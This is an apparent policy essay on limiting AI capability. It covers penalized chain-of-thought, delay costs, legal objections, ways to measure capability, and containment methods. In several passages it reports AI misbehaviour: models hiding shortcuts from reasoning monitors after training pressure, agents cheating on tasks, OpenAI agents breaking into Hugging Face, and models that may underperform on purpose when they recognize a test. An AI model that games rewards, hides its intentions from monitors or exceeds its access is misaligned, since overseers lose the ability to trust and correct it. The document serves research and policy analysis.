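If developers can't remove an unwanted ability, they might try to stop a model from thinking about using it. Training could penalize any written reasoning that mentions something forbidden. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning as well. A shortcut here is a way of getting a good score without doing the task, such as writing a program that passes a test but doesn't work.

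In *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, Cheng (2026) quotes figures from Google's safety report. During the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts also grew by 26%, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled.

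In a comparable run, Google kept the penalty from applying to the reasoning, and the model mentioned shortcuts about as often as before. This suggests that the penalty caused the model's silence about shortcuts. The run was small and not part of any production model, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere. OpenAI had found something similar in 2025. Its paper *CoT Monitoring* reports that one model could catch another cheating by reading its reasoning, and that this could work far better than looking only at actions and answers. Light training pressure against bad reasoning improved the agents' behavior, but under heavier pressure they kept cheating and learned to hide their intentions.

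A law that penalized models for what they write in their reasoning would probably have the same effect, and would destroy some of the best evidence of what the models are doing. A more sensible law would require companies to keep the reasoning readable and leave it out of the training score. Google already avoids penalizing its models' reasoning, and cites the accident as an example of why.

The accident is much weaker evidence against limiting what AI is able to think. Google's model kept its ability to take shortcuts, and the training evidently still rewarded some of them. The penalty only discouraged mentions of them. A model that has never learned how to enhance a pathogen has no such knowledge to conceal, and a compute cap doesn't depend on what a model writes about itself. Even at the end of Google's run, the reasoning was useful to anyone checking it, since it still mentioned nearly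 two-thirds of the model's shortcuts.

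## The case against limits on capability

Opponents of capability limits argue that delay leads to deaths, that limits concentrate power and infringe basic freedoms, and that AI isn't unusual enough to need limits. Some add that China would not stop developing advanced AI.

### What a year's delay costs

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, gives the most detailed account of the harm from delaying superintelligence. About 170,000 people die every day of disease, aging and other causes. He expects that a superintelligence that did what people wanted could cure diseases, reverse aging and help prevent wars, so each day without one means deaths it could have prevented. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for severe heart disease, where the operation might kill the patient but the disease certainly will, while other writers compare it to Russian roulette.

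His simplest model compares building superintelligence immediately with never building it. He assumes people alive today would live another 40 years on average without superintelligence. With it, they would live another 1,400, because their yearly risk of death would stay the same as a healthy 20-year-old's. On those numbers, building it raises average life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%.

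A choice between building it now and waiting a year is more realistic. The following example uses Bostrom's formula and rests on these assumptions:

- Developers could launch a superintelligence today, with a 10% chance that it would kill everyone at once.
- If it didn't, people would live another 1,400 years on average.
- Until the launch, people die at a constant rate that gives them 40 more years on average, so about 2.5% die each year.
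- Every year of life counts equally, and only people alive today count.

| Choice | Risk at launch | Average years of life left |
|---|---|---|
| Launch now | 10% | 1,260 |
| Wait a year, no safety progress | 10% | 1,230 |
| Wait a year, a little progress | 9% | 1,244 |
| Wait a year, break even | 7.8% | 1,260 |
| Wait a year, halve the risk | 5% | 1,298 |

Delaying the launch by a year loses people about 30 years of life each on average, mainly because some die before the launch and miss the long life they might have had. Each percentage point that the year of safety work takes off the risk gains them nearly 14 years, so the delay is worthwhile only if it cuts the risk from 10% to below about 7.8%.

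That result depends heavily on the assumptions. A death rate of 2.5% a year would mean about 200 million deaths, but 170,000 deaths a day is only about 62 million a year, or 0.75% of the population. At the lower rate, cutting the risk from 10% to 9.4% would justify a year's delay. Counting future generations would change the answer far more, because extinction would prevent all of their lives. Bostrom deliberately leaves them out of this paper, but notes that his earlier work found that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely.

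People also care about more than how long they live. When a reader raised this in a LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom answered that his calculation might be one part of a wider moral view. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström, who is 58 and fears that AI will kill him before he turns 65, calls the case for hurrying "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

Even on Bostrom's assumptions, the harm from delay is a much better argument against a permanent ban than against pacing. If safety work halved the risk every year, the best wait under his formula would be about a year and a half for an initial risk of 10%, and nearly four years for 50%. Amodei's extra year or two is well within that range. Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest once people can study the finished system, so he would move quickly until then and pause briefly before releasing it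 widely. He says the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

He also warns that a badly designed pause could increase the danger. If chips and algorithms kept improving while companies were forbidden to use them, capability might jump when the pause ended. A pause could also cause a recession. Slower science and growth do real harm, and although a society can make up lost income later, the deaths of people waiting for a cure are permanent.

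### Who would hold the technology

A government that limits capability often has to decide who may work near or above the limit. The Sanders–Casar bill would require a charter for companies that build advanced AI, and Miotti would let a single international consortium work above his cap.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to restricting powerful AI to a few developers. They argue that licensing reduces competition and leaves many products dependent on the same few models. A flaw in one model would then expose every product built on it, much as worms in the 2000s spread because so many computers ran Microsoft Windows. They also argue that only researchers at the permitted companies would have the deep access to the best models that safety research needs.

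The government would gain power too. In a 2026 follow-up, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that a ban on spreading powerful AI would keep expanding, because rivals can match the best models within months. A government might first require approval for new models, then restrict open-weight ones, and finally control what researchers may publish. Bostrom fears that the apparatus for enforcing a pause could push the world in a totalitarian direction. He adds that if the pause exempted national security, the work could shift to the military, which has less democratic oversight.

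Some critics also suspect the companies' motives. In June 2026, Anthropic called for the option of a coordinated slowdown, days after confidentially filing to sell shares to the public. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* reports that skeptics saw such announcements as a business strategy by a company that was still racing. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told the magazine he didn't believe the call was genuine.

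A fixed ceiling would probably weaken the leading companies' position, because they would have to stop there while their competitors caught up. Licenses and rising limits are more likely to protect the leaders, because a large company can more easily afford the tests required for each increase. Anthropic may therefore have a commercial reason to prefer pacing to a ban, although that doesn't make pacing a bad policy.

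Even without limits on capability, AI development is concentrated, because very few companies can afford to train a frontier model. Scher and colleagues fear that a few people might control an obedient superintelligence, which is an argument for stopping everyone from building one. A ban would give the governments enforcing it considerable new powers, but no company or consortium would have a superintelligence. The concentration of power is therefore a stronger objection to plans that let a few developers continue, such as Miotti's plan for a consortium, than to a ban on everyone.

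### Research, publication and private computing

Montana wrote the argument from liberty into law when its governor signed the Right to Compute Act on April 16, 2025 (Montana Free Press, *2025 Capitol Tracker*). It was the first such law in any state (MultiState, *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom*, 2025).

The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) declares that the rights to property and free expression in the state's constitution include a right to own and use computational resources. It defines these resources broadly enough to cover chips, algorithms and machine learning. Government restrictions on their lawful use must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". American courts apply a very similar test, called strict scrutiny, to the most serious restrictions on constitutional rights. Under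 the act, an interest is compelling only if the government can't achieve it by less restrictive means.

Montana would probably find it hard to justify a compute cap under that test, because it would have to show that something milder, such as mandatory safety testing, wasn't enough. But the act binds only state and local government, so a cap set by Congress would still apply in Montana.

The act also contains a small safety rule for critical infrastructure controlled by AI. The bill at first required a way to shut such systems down, but legislators replaced this with a duty to write a risk management policy, which the operator can do after the system is running.

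A federal limit would have to satisfy the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the amendment protects computer source code, because programmers use code to exchange ideas. A year later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, another appeals court agreed that code can be speech. But it upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did, not what it expressed.

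By the same reasoning, a limit on the operations used in a training run would probably survive, since it restricts the use of machines. Scher and colleagues' proposed ban on research into more capable general AI would be much more vulnerable, especially if it stopped scientists from publishing. An open model's weights are harder to classify. Publishing them shares research, but few people can read ideas in billions of numbers, and anyone with the right hardware can run the model.

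Kapoor and Narayanan point to earlier cases in which the government tried to restrict information and later retreated. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill that would have criminalized distributing any bomb-making information online. The version that passed covered only people who knowingly helped someone commit a crime. The government also restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who released some. Courts and the executive branch eventually rolled back the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping.

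In their 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor base their objection on the liberal democratic principle that the state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They think requiring a license to develop certain AI models could violate this principle.

Applied strictly, though, that principle would prevent a government from acting on almost any disputed forecast until the harm had happened. American law already restricts some dangerous knowledge, including nuclear weapon designs. In 1979 a federal judge temporarily stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. Supporters of limits can cite the judge's order as a precedent, but opponents can respond that it achieved little, because the government dropped the case after others published similar information.

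Current proposals would leave nearly all private computing alone. Even Scher and colleagues would let people keep more unmonitored hardware than an ordinary hobbyist or small business would buy. But as algorithms improve, a dangerous model will need less hardware, so a government would have to restrict ever smaller computers to keep the limit effective. The argument from liberty is therefore fairly weak against today's proposals, but it will grow stronger over time.

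### Is AI unusual enough to need a ceiling?

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI needs limits on its capabilities. They call it a normal technology, comparing it with electricity and the internet, which changed society enormously but took decades. A new AI method affects the economy only after companies have built products with it and people have changed how they work.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly enough for institutions to adapt while people stay in control. Electricity didn't show up in productivity statistics until nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and reorganize work. Narayanan and Kapoor note that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. Adoption is even slower where mistakes are dangerous. A tool that the company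 Epic built to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, seemed accurate in testing but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

Narayanan still defends this view. In a 2026 note on Anthropic's automation figures, he observes that AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies, yet these companies still need people, and the benefits for software users remain unclear.

The theory fits AI companies poorly, however, because they can use a new tool as soon as they build it. Scientific American reports that by June 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its systems, up from a few percent before early 2025. Electricity took longer than that to spread through factories. If AI speeds up AI research, capability could rise quickly even while hospitals and law firms adapt slowly.

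In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) discusses whether AI is a normal technology. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that he agrees with them about jobs but not about the risks. They concede that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for organizations to adopt AI, which is slow. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face didn't have to wait for that either.

Slow adoption also weakens the argument that limiting capability would mean giving up AI's benefits. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) called the gap between what AI could do and how most people used it "immense". If businesses and hospitals need years to make good use of existing models, they could keep benefiting from those models for some time after a ceiling stopped developers from building better ones.

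In a July keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) called the framework correct "unless and until" something like recursive self-improvement breaks the pattern. Forecasts of when that might happen differ widely. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Ege Erdil put the chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029 at around 20%, while Daniel Kokotajlo put it above 50%. They agreed that even the lower figure justified serious planning. In November, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano warned that AI might be able to take over within 6 to 12 months and called for a pause, according to Mowshowitz in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026).

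In *AI/ML Is Not Uniquely Powerful Enough To Need Controlling* (December 2017), the roboticist Rodney Brooks pointed out that engineers had reached the moon and built precise cruise missiles without AI. He argued that they could build swarms of killer drones without it too, so a government that disliked such weapons should ban what they do. He also challenged supporters of controlling AI to name one person who would have to behave differently under their rules, and to explain how that would make the world safer.

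Brooks's description of AI as very narrow was reasonable in 2017, but today's models write software, answer medical questions and break into computer networks. He also argued that what matters is the goal of the person using a technology. Nobody at OpenAI meant to attack Hugging Face, so a rule about human goals would not have covered the attack. Supporters of limits can now answer the first half of his challenge precisely, because Scher and colleagues' draft would require a company planning a training run above 10^24 operations to cancel it, though whether that would make the world safer is still in dispute.

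### Testing without a ceiling

Brooks had seen no rule he thought worth adopting, but many opponents of capability limits accept other kinds of regulation. James Broughel, an economist at the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, is nearly as skeptical of regulation as Brooks. In *Rules for Robots*, written around 2023, he criticizes proposals for licenses and a new AI agency as hasty and short on evidence, but he accepts regulation where markets have clearly failed and existing law isn't enough.

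Narayanan and Kapoor support transparency requirements, audits and legal protection for safety researchers, and they regard voluntary testing before release as a fairly mild intervention. They would put most of the effort into resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. For example, companies that make synthetic DNA could screen their orders, and governments could help hospitals and power grids find their security flaws. They admit that the US government hasn't been good at this kind of work.

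Narayanan is even open to one rule that would slow the growth of capability. In his note on Anthropic's figures, he writes that a closed loop in which AI improves itself is a more important and practical target for regulation than compute thresholds or superintelligence. His position is similar to Amodei's speed limit, although he and Amodei disagree about how near the danger is.

People who want no new rules at all are at odds with American public opinion. In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64% of US adults said that AI was developing too fast, and only 8% said too slowly.

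Accepting tests while rejecting ceilings on capability can be difficult. If a company can release a model that fails a test, the test only provides information. If the company has to pass before it may build anything more capable, the test becomes a limit on capability that rises each time the company passes, and someone has to decide what counts as more capable.

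## Can capability be measured well enough to write a limit?

A law that limits capability needs a measure that separates more dangerous systems from less dangerous ones. Regulators must be able to apply this measure before a system does any harm, and it must be hard for companies to manipulate. Existing proposals rely on definitions in words, training compute, perplexity, or tests of what a finished model can do.

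### Definitions in words

A legislature could describe the systems it wants to forbid, for example as those that outperform people at most intellectual tasks. A court would find that description hard to apply, because the result depends on which tasks are counted. Suppose a model outperforms most people at 60 of 100 listed tasks, which makes it illegal. If its developer persuades the court to add 30 tasks that AI does badly, the model outperforms most people at 60 of 130, or 46%, and becomes legal without having changed. The result also depends on which people the model is compared with. A system may draft better contracts than most people but worse ones than most lawyers.

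Some proposals define the forbidden system by its outcome, as any AI that could lead to human extinction. *The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome (a lawyer's take)*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the law has to be enforced before the harm occurs, since extinction would leave nobody to enforce it. The words "could lead to" cover a system that hasn't hurt anyone yet, but a prosecutor would have to prove that the system could cause extinction, and conclusive proof would come too late.

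In her post, the lawyer accepts that ordinary law is full of vague terms. A court that confuses murder with manslaughter does an injustice, but society survives it. She expects companies to treat a vague AI ban the way multinationals treat tax law, stopping just short of evasion while defeating most of the law's purpose.

She would instead forbid precursors, the specific conditions that make a catastrophe possible. Arms control often works this way. Nuclear inspectors look for 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, roughly enough for a bomb, and export rules restrict missiles that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometers. Neither requires proof that the owner could start a nuclear war. For AI, she suggests precursors such as the ability to replicate autonomously, acquire resources on a large scale or deceive people systematically, though she offers these only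 as illustrations.

The Sanders–Casar bill lists precursors, including the capacity to deceive humans, but doesn't give a number for any of them. Deception has no unit of measurement, unlike plutonium, which inspectors can weigh. Almost any chatbot can mislead somebody about something, so a precise rule would have to name a test and a score. The lawyer warns that if AI safety researchers don't do this work, policymakers will settle for whatever is easiest to measure, probably training compute.

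### Training compute

Compute's great advantage is that a company can calculate it before training begins. With 10,000 chips that each perform 10^15 useful operations per second, a run of 10^26 operations will take about 116 days. A regulator who knows the number of chips and how long they run can do the same arithmetic.

Several laws already use training compute to decide which models they cover. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, which gives the developer extra safety duties. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set their thresholds for frontier models at 10^26. These thresholds don't forbid any model, so setting one in the wrong place does less damage than it would in a ban.

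However, compute becomes a worse guide to capability every year because algorithms keep getting more efficient. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. At that rate, a capability that took 10^26 operations to reach would take about 1.7 × 10^25 after one year, 2.8 × 10^24 after two and 4.6 × 10^23 after three.

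The next table applies that rate to a model that takes exactly 10^26 operations today. It shows how long each threshold would keep covering equally capable new models.

| Threshold | Where it appears | Time until an equally capable model falls below it |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | Laws in California and New York | None |
| 10^25 | EU AI Act; temporary pause in the Sanders–Casar bill | 1.3 years |
| 10^24 | Prohibition in Scher and colleagues' draft agreement | 2.6 years |
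| 10^22 | Approval requirement in the same draft | 5.1 years |

Lowering a threshold tenfold therefore offsets about 15 months of progress, or about two years at the slower, threefold rate that Scher and colleagues assume. To keep the permitted capability steady at the faster rate, a regulator would have to cut the threshold to a sixth of its value every year.

Some of the best models already fall below the training-compute thresholds. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the essay *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the essay disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train. This puts them below the California and New York thresholds and well below Aguirre's proposed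 cap of 10^27.

Lower caps might have affected them. The Sanders–Casar pause would have covered any that used 10^25 operations or more, but Kaplan gave no exact figures. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a detailed Chinese account of the essay, reports that many used far fewer than 10^26 operations. Scher and colleagues' limit of 10^24 would probably have stopped most of them, since DeepSeek-R1 had already used four times that many by early 2025.

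Kaplan thinks a company might be able to stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 operations in one training run, even without slowing its research. According to 机器之心, Anthropic has argued since June for lowering the threshold for large developers to 10^25. At a sixfold yearly gain, that would make up for only about 15 months of progress.

Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies need so much of it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. A law could therefore limit the total compute a company uses to improve AI, instead of the compute in any single run. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, try to define what such a limit would cover. The simplest rule would count everything an AI company does, so the company couldn't evade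 the limit by relabeling its work. But then it couldn't put spare compute into safety, so Westover and Sheffield exempt some safety work and product development. In doubtful cases, they would rather count harmless work than miss work that speeds up AI development.

This is a better way to use compute as a measure, because a company can't escape the rule by improving its algorithms. But the rule limits how quickly capability grows without setting a maximum, and each unit of research compute may produce more progress as AI takes over more of the research.

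### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how well a pretrained model predicts text that it hasn't seen before. Developers give the model the beginning of a passage, note the probability it assigned to the token that really came next, and repeat this for every token. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how to turn the probabilities into a score. If the correct tokens had probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then:

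loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

perplexity = e^loss

His example is the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose that after "I", a model gives "really" a probability of 20%, then "like" 50% and "chocolate" 10%. The negative logarithms are 1.61, 0.69 and 2.30, so the loss is their average, 1.54. The perplexity is about 4.6, which means that on average the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 4.6 equally likely words. A better model might give the same words 25%, 50% and 20%, for a loss of 1.23 and a perplexity of 3.4.

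OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed this as a shared metric in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He argues that the many techniques in modern AI mostly harness intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a model to predict a very large body of data. Predicting well often requires working something out. If a report lists twelve monthly sales figures and then the total, a model can predict the total reliably only by adding them up.

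A single loss score also covers a wide range of abilities, and it levels off more slowly than the score on an ordinary test. It could give early warning of abilities that nobody has tested for. Developers can measure it before reinforcement learning, so they could stop before that stage, which may be risky.

Pachocki supported his proposal by publishing the losses of OpenAI's models, which companies rarely reveal. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, and Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. The seemingly small drop from 0.99 to 0.76 raises the typical (geometric mean) probability that a model gives the correct next token from about 37% to about 47%.

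The scores have recently fallen much faster. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted a trend to OpenAI's data and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. An unreleased OpenAI model had reached 0.732 by November. From there, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months at the recent rate, compared with nearly a year and a half at the earlier rate.

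Pachocki wants companies to agree on limits based on "perplexity and other measurements", and not to cross each limit until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI’s chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, notes that Pachocki's essay, like Altman and Brockman's later plan, gives no figure for the first limit. The published scores don't establish what that figure should be. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, objecting that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which score. OpenAI knows what its models could do at 0.76 because it built them, but nobody yet knows what a model at 0.69 could do.

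### What a limit on loss would miss

Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, but he gives three reasons not to base a limit on it alone. The most important is that loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning. As evidence, he compares the losses of several OpenAI models with their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one number. The last column shows what would have happened under a law forbidding any model with a loss below 0.89.

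| Model | Loss | Score on Anthropic's index | Under a limit of 0.89 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | Allowed |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | Allowed |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | Allowed |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | Forbidden |

The limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5. According to Faisal, Kaplan concludes that a low loss shows a model is at least fairly capable, but a high loss doesn't show it is weak. A capability limit needs an upper bound, because it has to guarantee that the systems it allows aren't too capable.

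Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's pretraining scores changed little from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, so nearly all the progress between them came from later stages of training. Since early 2026 the mismatch has reversed. Loss has been falling several times faster, but METR found no comparable acceleration in the capability index, according to 机器之心.

Kaplan's second objection is that companies could easily manipulate their loss, in this case to make a model look worse than it is. Developers usually make smaller and smaller adjustments to the weights toward the end of pretraining, which lowers the loss. A company could change that schedule, or train the model partly on a different objective, and report a higher loss without weakening the model it eventually sold. It would lose almost nothing by doing this, because customers don't pay for a low loss. To lower its score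 on a broad capability index, however, it would have to make its product worse or lie about the results, and an auditor would be more likely to catch that lie than a manipulated loss.

His third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies toward smaller pretrained models and heavier reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more dangerous. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks in which a model earns rewards. If one of them rewards the wrong behavior, more training makes the model better at it. Flawed environments contributed to some of the company's recent alignment incidents.

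Kaplan also published the results of an automated audit of four Claude models that had gone through the same later training. Lower scores mean less misaligned behavior, and the scores fell from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the smallest model, to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. He takes this as preliminary evidence that stronger pretraining makes alignment easier. The evidence is thin because it covers four models from one company, and because Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to recognize that it was being tested, which may have made it behave better.

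On the other side, OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves monitors less to read. Kaplan accepts this risk but expects monitoring models to improve along with the models they watch. He also worries that companies held at a pretraining limit could spend the wait finding better ways to train, a concern Lorica (2026) highlights in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. Bostrom's warning about a jump in capability after a pause applies here.

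These are strong objections to limiting loss alone, but Pachocki also proposed using other measurements. If a second limit covered the finished model, companies could no longer avoid the limit on loss by moving the work into reinforcement learning.

### Why the companies' scores don't compare

Anthropic's latest internal model has a loss of 0.225 and OpenAI's has a loss of 0.732, but these numbers can't be compared directly. OpenAI measured its models on unseen text from its own codebase, while Anthropic used different data and different units. Only the shapes of the two loss curves are comparable.

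The way software divides text into tokens also affects the score, as *Perplexity of a probability distribution* points out. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, so that the negative logarithms add up to 200 for each. If one model's software divides the passage into 250 tokens and the other's divides it into 200 longer ones, their losses per token are 0.80 and 1.00. A rule against losses below 0.90 would forbid the first model and allow the second.

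Even comparisons between one company's models can be doubtful. OpenAI divides text into tokens differently for GPT-4o than for GPT-4, and its published scores may not correct for that. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve comes from how the company measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits its sample of unseen text is small.

Regulators could remove some of these differences by scoring every model on the same secret text and dividing each score by the number of characters instead of tokens. They would still have to choose the text. Software code would favor a company that trained heavily on code, and novels would favor a different one. Regulators would also have to keep the text out of every company's training data, because a model that had memorized it would look far more capable than it was.

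### Testing the finished model

Tests of a finished model come closer to what a limit is meant to restrict, because they measure what the model can do after all its training. But a single test doesn't stay useful for long. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the best model scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so models can't legitimately score much above 93%, and the test can't show how much better the newest ones are.

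The Epoch Capabilities Index, maintained by the research group Epoch AI, gets around this by combining tests of different difficulty. Ho and colleagues developed the method using around 40 tests and 200 models. They assume that each model has a single level of capability, *C*. Each test has a difficulty, *D*, and a slope, *k*, which determines how quickly scores rise as models improve. The expected score follows an S-shaped curve, of which this is a standard form:

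score = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(C − D)))

Suppose a test has a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 1. A model with a capability of 2 should score 50%, and a model with a capability of 3 should score 73%. Models with capabilities of 8 and 9 would both score above 99%, too close to show which is more capable, but on a test with a difficulty of 8 and the same slope they would score 50% and 73%. A computer finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the known results. Models don't all have to take every test, as long as enough of them have taken tests in common.

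The index is useful for noticing sudden changes. In simulations, Ho and colleagues could use it to reliably detect a doubling in the speed of progress within two to three months. On real data, Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time companies turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning.

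But a single score for ability hides differences that matter for safety. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) reports overall scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. On software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 leads 167 to 164. A limit of 165 on the overall index would forbid Astra and allow Fable 5.1, even though Fable 5.1 is better at software engineering, the kind of work that most helps to build new AI.

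A law would also have to specify which version of the index to use. Anthropic's version includes internal tests as well as public ones, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, and scores Fable 5.1 at 174.6, more than 10 points above Epoch AI's figure. Anthropic tests Claude with its best internal settings but tests OpenAI's models with public settings, so even scores on the same version aren't strictly comparable.

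For particular dangers, a specific test is more informative than an index. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a way to test whether a model helps people make biological weapons. Researchers ask novices to simulate the main steps, some with the model's help and some without, and compare how often each group succeeds. Some developers' safety policies already describe the ability to give such help as intolerable without adequate safeguards. That ability is close to the precise precursor the lawyer wants.

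Such trials can be too small to support a precise limit, though. Suppose 4 of 40 novices succeed without the model and 12 of 40 succeed with it. The model seems to raise the success rate by 20 percentage points, but by a standard calculation the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 37 points. If the law set its limit at 15, the trial couldn't show whether the model was above or below it. The researchers would need many more novices, or the law would have to say whether a model with an unclear result is treated as over the limit.

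A failed test is also weak evidence that a model lacks an ability because, as with loss, a test result gives a lower bound on what the model can do. Suppose a model has a 0.5% chance of completing a particular cyberattack on each attempt. Evaluators who run it 20 times have about a 10% chance of seeing it succeed, while an attacker who runs it 1,000 times has more than a 99% chance. People may also get better results later by giving the model better tools or more computing time, and a model that recognizes a test might deliberately do badly.

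Supporters of pacing are most concerned about the abilities relevant to AI research, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities are becoming harder to measure.

### Kaplan's combination

Kaplan proposes keeping loss as an early warning and adding a capability score for the finished model, such as the Epoch index. Evaluators would also test whether a model can evade the systems that monitor it, and companies would measure how much AI is speeding up AI research. He wants independent evaluators inside the companies to check the results, including those for unreleased models.

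This answers his own objections to using loss fairly well. A company would gain little by moving work out of pretraining, because the index would include any capability added by reinforcement learning. It would also gain little by making a model's loss look worse, because the index would still reflect the model's capability. The tests of whether a model can evade monitors measure a danger directly, which neither compute nor a general score does.

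A set of measures isn't yet a limit, because someone would have to choose a threshold for each measure and decide how to combine them. If crossing any one threshold stopped a company, a faulty test could hold up a harmless model. If a company were stopped only after crossing all of them, a model that was very good at evading monitors could remain legal because its general score was low. Precaution is a reason to choose the first rule, but that rule gives companies a strong reason to argue over every test.

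A capability limit is also harder to enforce in time, because a company can calculate compute before a training run but can't test a finished model until it has built one. Anthropic's best released model, Fable 5.2, scores 179.4 on the company's index, and its best internal model in November scored 186.3. If the limit had been 180, tests of the finished internal model would have shown that it was well over only after the company had built it.

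Developers can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, which gives them some warning. But o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o despite having almost the same loss, so a forecast from loss alone could be far too low. This supports Scher and colleagues' advice to set the limit well below the dangerous level, though that limit would forbid some harmless systems.

A legislature could also decide in advance what happens to a model that turns out to be over the limit. It might order the company to delete the model, or let the company keep it but forbid certain uses, such as research on making AI more capable. A small measurement error would matter less if the company could keep the model, but safety would then depend on whether people could enforce the restrictions.

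## Do limits on action hold against a more capable system?

When a company restricts a very capable model, the model may be better than the company's staff at finding ways around the restrictions. A limit on what such a model may do works only if the model can't break it or isn't inclined to.

### Restricting a system or shaping its aims

Bostrom's account of the problem in *Superintelligence* rests on this distinction. What he calls motivation selection shapes a system's aims, so that it would respect a limit even if it could break it. The law-following agents that O'Keefe and colleagues want are an example. What he calls capability control restricts what the system is able to do, whatever it wants. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, list its main forms:

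- boxing, which cuts the system off physically or limits the information that passes in and out
- incentives, which make the system depend on rewards that people control
- stunting, which means running the system on inferior hardware or giving it inferior data
- tripwires, which shut the system down automatically if it becomes too dangerous.

Despite the name, only stunting makes the system less capable. The other methods are mostly ways of enforcing limits on what it does.

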